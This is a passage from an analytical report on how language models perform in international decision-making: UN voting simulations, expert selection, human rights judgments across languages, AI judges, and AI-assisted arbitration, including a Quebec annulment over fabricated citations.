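Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did better. On a score where 100 means a perfect match with the real votes, GPT-4o-mini reached 28 in the role of China, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reached 56 and 67. The team also gave ordinary models similar past drafts, with the real votes and the delegates' speeches, and let them practise. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score for Russia from 41 to 59 but cut Llama's from 72 to 54, and it made Mistral and Qwen worse overall. These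 are small or older models, so the errors of current ones may differ in size.

Three members of the team ran a follow-up test in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026). They told four models that a veto had blocked resolutions that the Council had in fact adopted, and asked which country had probably cast it. Three of the models named Russia most often, and Mistral did so for 584 of roughly 655 resolutions. GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often, 394 times to Russia's 240, although the team describes Russia as the main target for every model. The models hardly ever named the United Kingdom.

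The team counts every such answer as bias, since nobody vetoed these resolutions. That seems too strict. The question forces a guess, and a well-informed person might also guess Russia, which voted against 32 of the 66 failed drafts, more than any other member. But the United States voted against 27 of them. Mistral blamed the United States only 22 times, which is harder to explain by the voting record.

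### Picking the UN's human rights experts

The UN Human Rights Council appoints independent experts to investigate and report on particular rights or countries. It filled 17 of these posts at one session this year, according to CGLJ's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026). Five ambassadors screen the applicants and recommend a shortlist of three for each post, according to *UN experts*, a notice by ISHR, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for merit-based selection.

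*AI as UNHRC decision-maker*, a working paper that the researcher Ljubiša Bojić presents on his website, compares twelve models with 168 of these selections. Each model chose from the applicants for each post. The paper measures merit by six documented qualifications: UN experience, human rights work, legal work, a doctorate, education in human rights, and languages. It ranks the chosen candidate among the applicants for that post, on a scale where a random pick averages 50 and the best-qualified applicant gets 100.

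By this measure, the models' candidates were about as good as the human panels'. But the test is not very demanding, since a spreadsheet that added up the six qualifications would score 100 every time. It also leaves out things that a panel has to judge, such as whether a former diplomat would be independent enough to criticise their own government.

The models might also have remembered who got the job. To check, the study asked each model to name the real appointee without showing it any candidates. The models named the right person between 2% and 76% of the time, but the merit of their choices was about the same across that range, so memory probably doesn't explain the merit result.

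The models' choices differed systematically from the applicant pool by region and gender. Most clearly, they chose Latin American candidates more often than the pool would predict, although nobody had asked them to. A government whose candidates lost out could reasonably object, but it would have trouble detecting this tendency in any single decision because each chosen candidate would have a respectable CV.

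The procedure also mattered. The study had each model choose a winner directly, then simulate a committee of men and women from different regions. The committee's choice differed from the direct one in 46% of competitions. Simulated members voted for candidates of their own region or gender far more than the other members did, which shifted the results because the committee's make-up differed from the applicants'. So whoever designs the committee would have a large influence on who wins, even with the same model and applications.

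### Would more models help?

Taking a majority vote among several models can reduce the effect of one model's bias if their errors are independent. With three such models, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one model.

In *AI as UNHRC decision-maker*, a majority vote of all twelve models agreed with the human panels only half as often as the best single model did. Bojić attributes this to the models sharing the same leanings. Suppose a panel appointed a lawyer from Ghana. If one model picks her but two others share a preference for Latin America and pick a candidate from Chile, the majority vote discards the one answer that matched the panel's.

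But recall could also explain the lower agreement. The memory check compared recall with merit, not with agreement. A model that recalls most of the real appointees could agree with the panels for that reason alone, and pooling it with eleven models that recall few of them would lower agreement even if the models had no common bias. Repeating the comparison on appointments made after the models' training ended would help test this. The best single model is also a demanding standard, because it can be identified only after the panels' choices are known. And a human panel can be wrong, so agreeing with it less does not necessarily mean choosing worse.

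The UN votes support the same conclusion, and they raise no question of memory. GPT-5 and Gemini each supported so many of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed that they must both have voted yes on at least 1,671, or 79%. If the two models formed a committee of three with Claude Sonnet, its abstentions would not change the result on those resolutions. Chupilkin warns that models with a common habit of agreeing can reinforce it when researchers combine them. A treaty secretariat that pooled three models for balance could get a more confident version of what they had in common. It would do better to keep the individual answers and look at the items on which the models disagreed.

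### The same question in another language

Delegates work in different languages, and a model's answer can depend on which one they use. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, note that there is little evidence on how political bias varies between languages. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, provide some evidence. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance by restricting movement after a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and scored each model's answer from 1 (strongly rejects the measure) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

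Most models accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The old GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models were more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, than civil and political ones. They also accepted more limits when the government cited a natural disaster than when it cited civil unrest.

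If Chinese and Spanish officials ask the same model, in their own languages, whether a curfew after an earthquake is acceptable, they might get different advice, and each side could believe it had consulted a neutral source. Some of the difference could come from translation. The team used Google Translate for the scenarios, then translated the answers back into English before a model scored them. It advises particular caution with Zulu. But translation errors would not obviously push so many models towards accepting limits in the same two languages.

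A one-sentence instruction changed the scores even more. Gemma 3 averaged 2.27 by default but endorsed nearly every restriction when the prompt described it as a staunch defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. An official who wanted a particular answer could get it from most of these models by adding the right instruction, and someone who saw only the answer would not know the official had done so.

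### Is a one-word answer a considered judgment?

A lawyer could object that most of this evidence is unfair to the models. A model that can answer only "support" or "oppose" can't endorse a resolution's aim while rejecting its fourth paragraph. Delegates also vote in one word, but they have read the file, have instructions from their capital, and can explain the vote afterwards. A forced answer may show only what a model produces when it can't think first or qualify what it says.

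Some of the evidence supports this. Samway and colleagues asked models for both a number and a written paragraph, and the two gave quite different results for some models, notably Llama 3.3. The reasoning models that played Security Council members matched the real votes better than ordinary models did. A careful reader of the outer space resolution would want to support it with reservations.

But longer answers did not remove the bias. Samway and colleagues compared the models with four people on 20 scenarios. None of the models differed significantly from the people when they gave numbers, but nine of eleven did when they wrote paragraphs, and most of those accepted more restrictions than the people had. With only four people, this is weak evidence against the idea that models come closer to human judgment when they can answer at length.

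The country-swapping study is stronger evidence because its models wrote full legal analyses. All seven were less even-handed with countries in conflict or tension than with fictional countries or pairs like France and Germany. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller of the two Qwen models. Some of the raw unevenness was noise, since rewording the first sentence of a prompt also changed the answers. Abboud and colleagues allowed for this and still found a larger effect from swapping countries in conflict.

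The uneven treatment appeared mostly in word choice, how serious the act sounded and who got the blame. In 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs, the smaller Qwen model also dismissed the scenario as false for one country but not the other. A one-word test would miss most of this. Another model did the scoring, but hiding the country names from it barely changed the results.

So the one-word format affects the size of the bias, and sometimes its direction, but does not create it. Careful deliberation remains untested, because Abboud and colleagues switched the models' reasoning off or kept it low. The direct test would be to rerun Chupilkin's resolutions ten times each with a reasoning model that writes a legal analysis before it votes. If the votes changed often between runs, they could not be called judgments. The objection would be much weaker if the votes stayed the same and the written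 reasons addressed the disputed clauses.

The objection also matters less in practice, because an institution that lets a model decide eventually needs it to answer yes or no, or to give a name, however long it reasons first.

### Neutral compared with what?

These studies measure bias against conflicting standards. Choi and colleagues describe two in their follow-up. A model can be unbiased because it portrays each country as it really behaves, or because it treats all countries alike. They choose the first standard for international relations, while the country-swapping study uses the second. If Russia vetoes more drafts of a certain kind than France does, a model that predicts this is unbiased by the first standard but may be biased by the second.

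Even the first standard needs a value judgment when there is no vote to compare with. To measure how cooperative each permanent member is, the follow-up study gives half a point for a vote in favour, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a vote against, then adjusts for who drafted the text. On this scale China is the most cooperative member in most areas of the Council's work, so the models, which often called China uncooperative, appear biased against it. Someone who thinks a state can also obstruct by abstaining would score abstentions lower and might find less bias in the same answers.

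A model that abstains can still affect the result. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect on that count as a vote against. If Claude Sonnet abstained as often in the Council as it did in the General Assembly experiment, it could help defeat a draft, even though abstaining may look more cautious than GPT-5's support.

None of the models tested was neutral by the standard its testers applied. A neutral model may still be possible for a narrow task if the people using it can agree on what it should match. A foreign ministry can test a model on resolutions where the ministry has already settled its position, see how often the model gives the same answer, and look closely at the misses. Chupilkin recommends tests of this kind against a government's own policy documents. A secretariat that serves 193 states has no such record because the states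 disagree about the answers. It would have to choose a standard first, and member states could dispute that choice just as they dispute the resolutions.

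## How do AI systems decide legal cases compared with human judges?

The experiments with UN records could only compare models with governments and panels, because a vote in the General Assembly has no legally correct answer. Judges are supposed to apply the law, and where it is clear, researchers can check whether a model applies it too. Two researchers at the University of Chicago started with an appeal from the Yugoslavia tribunal.

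### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They compared its decisions with those of 31 US federal judges who had decided the same appeal in an earlier experiment. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the judges' results in 2016, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, so none of the judges could have used ChatGPT.

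CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the material came from a real case at the tribunal. According to Nancy Rapoport, a law professor who reviewed the study with a federal judge, the judges and the model received a set of facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and of the lower court's opinion.

The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same legal point. The table assumes the lower court convicted and shows how two imaginary judges would decide the appeal, one who cares only about precedent and one who cares only about sympathy.

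| Defendant | Precedent | Judge guided only by precedent | Judge guided only by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic | Supports the conviction | Upholds it | Upholds it |
| Unsympathetic | Contradicts the conviction | Overturns it | Upholds it |
| Sympathetic | Supports the conviction | Upholds it | Overturns it |
| Sympathetic | Contradicts the conviction | Overturns it | Overturns it |

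The two imaginary judges disagree only in the middle rows. Researchers can separate the effect of precedent from the effect of sympathy by comparing all four versions.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment showed a similar pattern. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern and were influenced by the defendant's portrayal. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

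The result is clearer for the model than for the judges. The 31 judges were split across four versions, about eight per version, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. They were also American judges working alone on a foreign tribunal's law, whereas international judges usually deliberate in panels. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the 2016 study or the original case, a possibility that testing with a newly written case would rule out.

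### Formalism

Lawyers call a judge a formalist if the judge applies the legal rules to the facts and disregards everything else, including whether the result seems fair. Legal realists argue that judges have never really worked this way, and that sympathy, experience and social context also shape their decisions. Posner said "the AI was a formalist" in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School summarises in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

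By then he and Saran had run a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, which mainly tested GPT-5. They again borrowed a test that federal judges had already taken, this one designed by Klerman and Spamann. Participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident in one of those two states.

The answer depended on the law of the judge's own state, which supplied either a rule or a standard. A rule is firm, such as one that applies the law of the place of the accident. A standard leaves more to the judge, who may have to decide, for example, which state has the closest connection with the dispute.

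GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. According to press accounts, the 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing between the two states.

That comparison is harsh on the judges because Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error. They acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may have been using the discretion it allows. Discretion probably doesn't explain all the departures, though. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Posner said in his lecture that some of them made plain factual or legal mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the clerks who normally research technical questions like this one for federal judges.

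Gemini 3 Pro made no errors either, but some other models did. Posner and Saran conclude that models are moving towards perfect formalism as they develop. They leave open whether this makes the models better or worse than human judges.

A larger study suggests that the formalism depends on what the model is told to do. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, some of them judges. The six experiments used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide by justice.

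So a model's formalism may come less from a fixed judicial character than from how completely it follows its instructions. Someone would have to write an AI judge's instructions, and a single sentence in them could determine whether a sympathetic claimant ever wins. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Requiring them to give reasons changed little.

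Katz and Zamir also found that supplying precedents had little effect on the models, while precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. In the appeal, the precedent largely determined what the law was, but precedents may have added little to the short cases if those already stated a clear rule.

### Which precedent would a formalist follow?

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments involved a dispute between states, where precedent works differently. Under Article 59 of the ICJ's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case. The Court usually follows its earlier judgments, as it did when it applied the effective control test again in 2007, but it isn't required to. Criminal tribunals are closer to a system of precedent because their trial judges normally follow their appeals judges. The war crimes appeal therefore came from a part of international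 law where a formalist has relatively clear guidance.

If GPT-4o had decided the Tadić appeal in 1999 with the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment as precedent, it would probably have upheld the trial judges, who had followed that judgment. The human appeals judges departed from it. That was an error if rulings are assessed by whether they follow ICJ precedent, but the departure improved the law if the ICJ's test let states escape responsibility too easily.

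A model deciding such a case today would find both the effective control test and the overall control test in the case law, and it couldn't determine which court to follow through formalism alone. Participants in the experiment received the precedent with the case, but in a real dispute each side argues for its own precedents.

Consistency would still have some value. Two American energy companies, CMS and LG&E, sued Argentina under the same investment treaty over measures it took during its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002. One tribunal rejected Argentina's defence that it had acted out of necessity, while the other accepted it for part of the crisis. A single model hearing both claims would have been more likely to treat the companies alike. But if it had misread the treaty, it would have repeated the error for every later claimant, with no second tribunal to disagree.

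Some international rules also require the kind of balancing that Katz and Zamir's models failed to do. Where two states' claims at sea overlap, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires an "equitable solution". The ICJ normally starts with a line at equal distance from both coasts, then considers whether the circumstances require moving it, such as when one coast is much longer. A model told to apply the law might keep the original line without considering a shift, and one told to be fair might ignore the line altogether. This is a guess, because a maritime case differs greatly from a short invented one, but researchers could test it on boundaries that the Court has already drawn.

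### The case against models in judges' chambers

Applying a rule is easier once someone has established what it means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) examines proposals to have models help establish that meaning. For example, the American judge Kevin Newsom, when deciding whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman have proposed the same method for contracts. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, went further and had Claude write whole judicial opinions from case files.

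Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. They have two objections, which they call gaps.

AI systems' answers change too easily to be reliable. Researchers reworked the proponents' own examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could change the output, often by enough to alter who would win. They compare the method to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

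A model's answer could be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong thing, a problem called the epistemic gap. A model's prediction of likely text is evidence of what a word means only if it matches how the relevant people use the word. Training on a huge amount of text, which supporters of the method cite, doesn't establish that match.

This objection is stronger for treaties than for insurance policies. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to begin with the ordinary meaning of the terms, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Suppose a judge asks a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of "accident" in the Warsaw Convention, which was signed in 1929 and whose authentic text is in French. An answer in English, based largely on text from the internet age, may be weak evidence of what the signatory governments agreed to.

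Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a judge's opinion carries weight partly because it records an honest effort to reason from the sources to a result. A model can produce the same kind of text without that effort, so a persuasive opinion no longer shows that anyone made it. Posner likewise noted, as one obstacle to AI judges, that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he also described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. Models therefore differ from people on this point less than the criticism suggests, unless people's stated reasons are a much better guide to how they decided than models' are.

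Catanzaro argues in *The Dead Law Theory* that models handle symbols without access to their meaning, so interpretation by machine is a category error that no better model could fix. If he is right, a model could reach the same result as the ICJ in every case and still not have interpreted a treaty. That could be a reason to refuse its decisions, but it does not help predict how often they would differ from a judge's.

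Grimmelmann and colleagues discuss how experiments and adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make the method fail, could give a model's output some legal weight.

### Do the objections hold for newer models?

The reliability objection combines two problems, one of which is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. The evidence on this has become more favourable to the models, at least for questions with a clear legal answer. Katz and Zamir found far less variation among the models' decisions than among people's, and GPT-5 got the law right every time in the accident case.

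Irrelevant changes to a prompt can also alter a model's answer. Harvard Law School reports that Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, tested 16 commercial models on 100 questions of interpretation, using more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world could affect its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Chen also found that answers were inconsistent over time, so a court that put the same question to the same product a few months later could get a different answer.

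These findings can both be true because the accident case had a correct answer that followed from a stated law, while how to classify a tomato depends on where one draws the line. Chen suggests that agreement across many models and prompts may identify the easy questions, such as whether a car is a vehicle. States rarely spend years litigating questions that easy. In the "national origin" case, ICJ judges disagreed about what those two words meant. A useful test would be to change irrelevant details in case files involving terms like that one and count how often the AI's decision changed.

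Human judges should take the same test. Chen assumes that a person would give the same answer about the tomato six months later. That seems likely, but it is less certain for court cases. Wills, who tests models on simplified criminal cases, cites research in which the order of the evidence influenced legal professionals, including judges. If changing the order of the pleadings affected ICJ judges as much as it affected a model, instability would be a reason to improve both rather than to prefer the judges.

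Decisions also vary with the choice of model. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that different models reflect different views of what a contract is, so choosing one is a legal decision. Rizner is a product manager at a legal software company, so he has a commercial interest in courts taking the choice seriously. He proposes that the parties name a "model of record" in advance. Two states could do this in an arbitration agreement, which would prevent a disagreement over versions. It would also give both sides a reason to test every candidate model on their own dispute before agreeing to one.

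Newer models do less to close the epistemic gap, because a model can become more consistent without its answers becoming better evidence of what a treaty's parties meant. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) warn that the way companies design and develop chatbots may encourage lawyers to misuse them, but still see a place for models alongside other tools. For a treaty, researchers could check a model's reading against the negotiating records and the parties' later statements.

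### Does general progress carry over to law?

Most of these studies used models well behind the current ones, but improvement at other tasks does not guarantee improvement in legal work. At the University of Maryland's law school, professors graded OpenAI's o3 on their final exams, on the same curve as the students, and it received marks from A+ to B. They repeated the exercise a year later with GPT-5.5, which did not noticeably outperform o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*, although o3's lower marks had left room for improvement.

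One school's exams are a small sample, and they may test skills that the newer model's training did not target. Still, the results are a reason for caution about a common inference from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" has grown very fast, but it is based mainly on software tasks.

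Developers can train a model to write software by letting it try thousands of times and rewarding programs that pass their tests. No comparable test shows whether a judgment on a sea border is correct. Some progress in software probably does carry over to legal work, because a model that can work for hours without losing track can also read an entire case file and compare every witness statement. That would help most with finding and describing, the lower stages of delegation. It is less clear that it would help a model choose between two legal tests when respectable courts support both.

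When researchers have compared older and newer models on a judge's task, the newer ones were better formalists. More progress of this kind would make an AI judge less like the federal judges in the experiments, who departed from the rules more often. Whether those departures have value depends on legitimacy as much as accuracy.

### The parts of judging outside the case file

The judges and the model in the war crimes appeal received the facts already written out. International judges often have to establish the facts first. Suppose a state denies that its officers helped rebels in a neighboring country plan an offensive, and it refuses to release the military records. Two former rebels testify that the officers were there, but the state that is suing has promised them both asylum. The judges must decide whether to believe the witnesses and what to infer from the missing records. A model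 that applies the overall control test perfectly will still reach the wrong result if it misjudges this evidence.

Researchers could extend the experiments by giving models and judges the raw evidence from a concluded trial, including testimony that later turned out to be false, and comparing how well they identify the false testimony. Transcripts would still leave out how a witness behaved in court, and a model that only reads could not ask the witness a follow-up question.

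It is harder to test how a model handles contested values because there is no agreed correct answer. The choice between effective and overall control depends partly on whether it is worse to let a state escape responsibility for killings it made possible or to blame it for killings it did not order. Katz and Zamir's models could follow an instruction to favour law or justice, but a judge in such a case has to decide how much weight to give each. The researchers could compare a model's reasons with the separate and dissenting opinions that ICJ judges publish. This would show whether the model recognises the considerations that divided the judges, but not whether it gives them the right weight.

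Finally, a state can ignore the result. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the ICJ gave its judgment, and it never paid the reparations the Court said it owed. International judges know this can happen, and they may write a narrower judgment or send the parties back to negotiate. Posner makes a related point about domestic judges, who respond to other courts and to political and social pressure in ways that would be hard to reproduce in a machine.

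The two-by-two design could be adapted to this problem. Half the files would state that the losing government will probably refuse to comply, and the other half that it has always complied before. A strict formalist would decide both versions the same way. The comparison would need international judges, because a US federal judge seldom has to worry that a losing party with its own army will leave the court's jurisdiction.

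## How far have AI systems already entered international decisions?

The experiments on judging used simulated cases. In real disputes, AI systems have gone furthest in arbitration, where the courts of most countries will enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. Companies arbitrate over unpaid bills and broken contracts, while states mostly arbitrate against foreign investors. The parties can largely choose their own procedure, so an arbitration institution can offer them an AI system without waiting for new legislation or a treaty.

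### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit organisation that administers arbitrations. In November 2025, it and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), launched a system called the AI Arbitrator (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It was open only to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that this excludes any case that depends on whether a witness is telling the truth.

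The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Experts then refined it with labelled examples.

Suppose a roofer claims $80,000 from a building contractor, who refuses to pay because the roof leaks. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, set out what would happen:

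1. *Consent.* The roofer files the claim and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If the contractor refuses but the building contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary human arbitrator.
2. *Submissions.* Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal sources, with ten business days for each round.
3. *Summary.* The AI summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law. Both sides can correct the summaries.
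4. *Analysis.* The AI identifies the key issues and analyses them. A human arbitrator can edit the list of issues and comment on the analysis, which the parties do not see.
5. *Draft award.* The AI writes an award with brief reasons, including any damages. The parties don't see this either.
6. *Final award.* The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator who will check its draft. It chooses from the AAA's roster, and it picks the replacement if a party objects to the first choice.

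The arbitrator has little time. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments on the summaries. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay, so an arbitrator who charged $500 an hour could spend at most five hours on the roofer's claim, even if the AAA kept nothing. That may be plenty for a short file, but it isn't enough to redo the work from the beginning.

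The system describes, weighs and recommends. AAA documents differ on whether it also decides under review. Under the rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which sounds like the fifth stage of delegation. On its product page, however, the AAA denies that the tool makes case decisions on its own. Mayer Brown quotes an AAA official who described the system as "designed to replicate a human judgment". If the human does more than sign the draft, recommending is the better label, because the draft has no effect until a human signs it.

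The best evidence on that would be how often human arbitrators change the draft, especially who wins. The rules and the product page don't give a figure, and neither does the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the AI's errors. The parties can't work it out because they see only the final award. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators approved 98% of drafts, the drafts might be excellent or the checking might be poor. The AAA could find out which by putting deliberate errors in some drafts during a training exercise and counting how many the arbitrators caught.

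The AI Arbitrator may not have issued many awards yet. It had issued none by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. At that time the system handled only construction disputes, but the American Arbitration Association has since opened it to other commercial cases.

The AAA advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. But it published the same percentages in October 2025, before the launch, so they must have come from testing. It has also projected that a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of between 40% (from 75 days to 45) and 50% (from 60 days to 30).

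In March 2026 the AAA added a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The decision isn't binding, but it could still end disputes. If the simulator predicts that the roofer will lose, the roofer may settle for a small sum or drop the claim, and no human arbitrator will look at it. The simulator could also affect which cases reach the AI Arbitrator. The two tools use the same reasoning, so a party that loses in the simulator has a good reason to refuse consent to the AI Arbitrator and ask for a human one.

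### Asking for authorities and asking who should win

Most arbitrators don't work under the AAA's AI rules. If they use a chatbot in an ordinary case, they have to look to professional bodies' guidelines, which are generally advice rather than law. Two of the best known come from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC).

An article on Mondaq that compares them uses two kinds of question to explain the distinction they make. An arbitrator might have to decide whether a financial crisis excuses a state from compensating a foreign investor. She could ask a model to find earlier awards on the defence of necessity, which is close to the legal research arbitrators have long done with databases, textbooks and assistants. If she also asked whether this state's defence should succeed, she would be asking the model to do the job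 the parties appointed her to do.

In a borderline case, she might form a provisional view and ask the model for the best arguments against it. This is acceptable under the article's approach if she assesses the arguments herself. If the model produces a decisive point that neither side has raised, she should put it to both sides before relying on it.

Guidance for arbitrators roughly allows them to have AI describe material but not weigh it. CIArb's 2025 guideline allows arbitrators to use AI to work faster and better but warns them not to "relinquish their decision-making powers". SVAMC's is stricter and forbids them to delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* reports that guidance from institutions in Vienna and Stockholm takes a similar position. The AAA's own guidance for arbitrators in ordinary cases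 does too. An arbitrator who privately had a chatbot do what the AI Arbitrator does would breach all of them. For the AI Arbitrator, the AAA relies on both parties' advance agreement and on the human signature at the end.

The line is hard to apply. CIArb advises against delegating even research where the result could influence a decision, and it's hard to think of useful legal research that couldn't. A list of authorities can also favour one side. An arbitrator who asked a permitted research question could receive a list that included the CMS award against Argentina but omitted the conflicting LG&E award.

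Many arbitrators have dealt with a similar problem when employing a secretary. The London Court of International Arbitration forbids a tribunal to delegate its decision to a secretary, but its guidance lets the secretary write the first draft of an award if the parties approve and the tribunal supervises. An AI draft under the same conditions does not seem obviously worse. But a secretary is a named person with duties of independence and confidentiality, and the arbitrator can ask them why a draft leaves out a case. It may be much harder to find out where an AI's answer came from or what its provider does with the file.

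The parties may not know that an arbitrator used AI. CIArb encourages arbitrators to consult the parties first and to give up a tool if the parties disagree about it. SVAMC generally does not require disclosure, but arbitrators must disclose their use of AI before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. The National Academy of Arbitrators, an American body for labour disputes, is the strictest of the three, requiring both parties' consent before an AI assists with any part of the decision.

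### A Quebec court annuls an award

The clearest case of an arbitrator overstepping concerned a care home in Montreal. The home had kept beds ready for a public health authority and claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it received no residents. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under their agreement, the home or its association had 90 days to give written notice of disagreement, but the association did not do so until August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

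The home and the association then went to court, and in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

Quebec law, like the law of many countries, bars courts from reviewing the merits of an arbitral award, so the judge could not annul the award just because it was wrong. A court can intervene if the arbitrator did not follow the procedure the parties had agreed on. The judge had to consider whether there had been a significant breach of that procedure, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it had affected the award. A minor irregularity that made no difference to the outcome would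 not be enough.

The health authority pointed out that the Code of Civil Procedure does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, so the judge had to explain why a ban on delegation was still part of the procedure. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and could expect him to decide. The arbitrator also had to keep his deliberations secret, which rules out sharing them with outsiders. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often discovers that a first impression was mistaken only when trying to justify it. The same principles allow clerks, research assistants and translators, as long as the decision-maker stays responsible for the text.

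The award failed because of its citations. Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law* reports that the arbitrator relied on an article nobody could trace, four court decisions that did not exist, and a fifth that was real but irrelevant. These references made up most of the award's legal basis. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result, and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He added that not every award that contains false references or was drafted with AI help should fail.

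The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. The care home had also argued that a 90-day limit was against public policy, but the judge rejected this, partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar clause. He annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached it, even though its outcome may have been right. A more accurate model would have avoided the false citations, but it would not have met the parties' expectation that the person they chose would decide the case.

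The judge inferred from the false references that the arbitrator had delegated to AI, but this is less certain than the judgment suggests. A commenter using the arbitrator's name denied it under *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a report on the case by the legal news site Droit-inc. The commenter claimed to have written the whole award alone and only afterwards added references suggested by others, as illustration, without checking them. Nobody has verified who wrote the comment, but if it is true, any AI involved only found sources, and did so after the arbitrator had reached his decision.

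An arbitrator could instead ask a model who should win, adopt its reasoning, and then carefully check that every citation is real. That arbitrator would have delegated far more than the commenter admits to, but this would be much harder to detect because the award would contain nothing to alert a court. Looking for false citations will also catch fewer people as models get better at citing real cases.

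The judge's account of AI is also partly out of date. He wrote that computer programs are too rigid for decisions that need discretion because they follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result. This describes older software better than language models, which can change their answer when someone rewords the question.

Other courts are facing the same issue. An earlier American case, LaPaglia v. Valve, was the first to raise the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec's courts jointly issued guidelines in September 2026 that restrict their judges' use of generative AI and describe judging as a fundamentally human responsibility.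 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, held a colloquium in February 2026 that was partly about whether an arbitrator's use of AI could make an award unenforceable.

### The UN, international courts and foreign ministries

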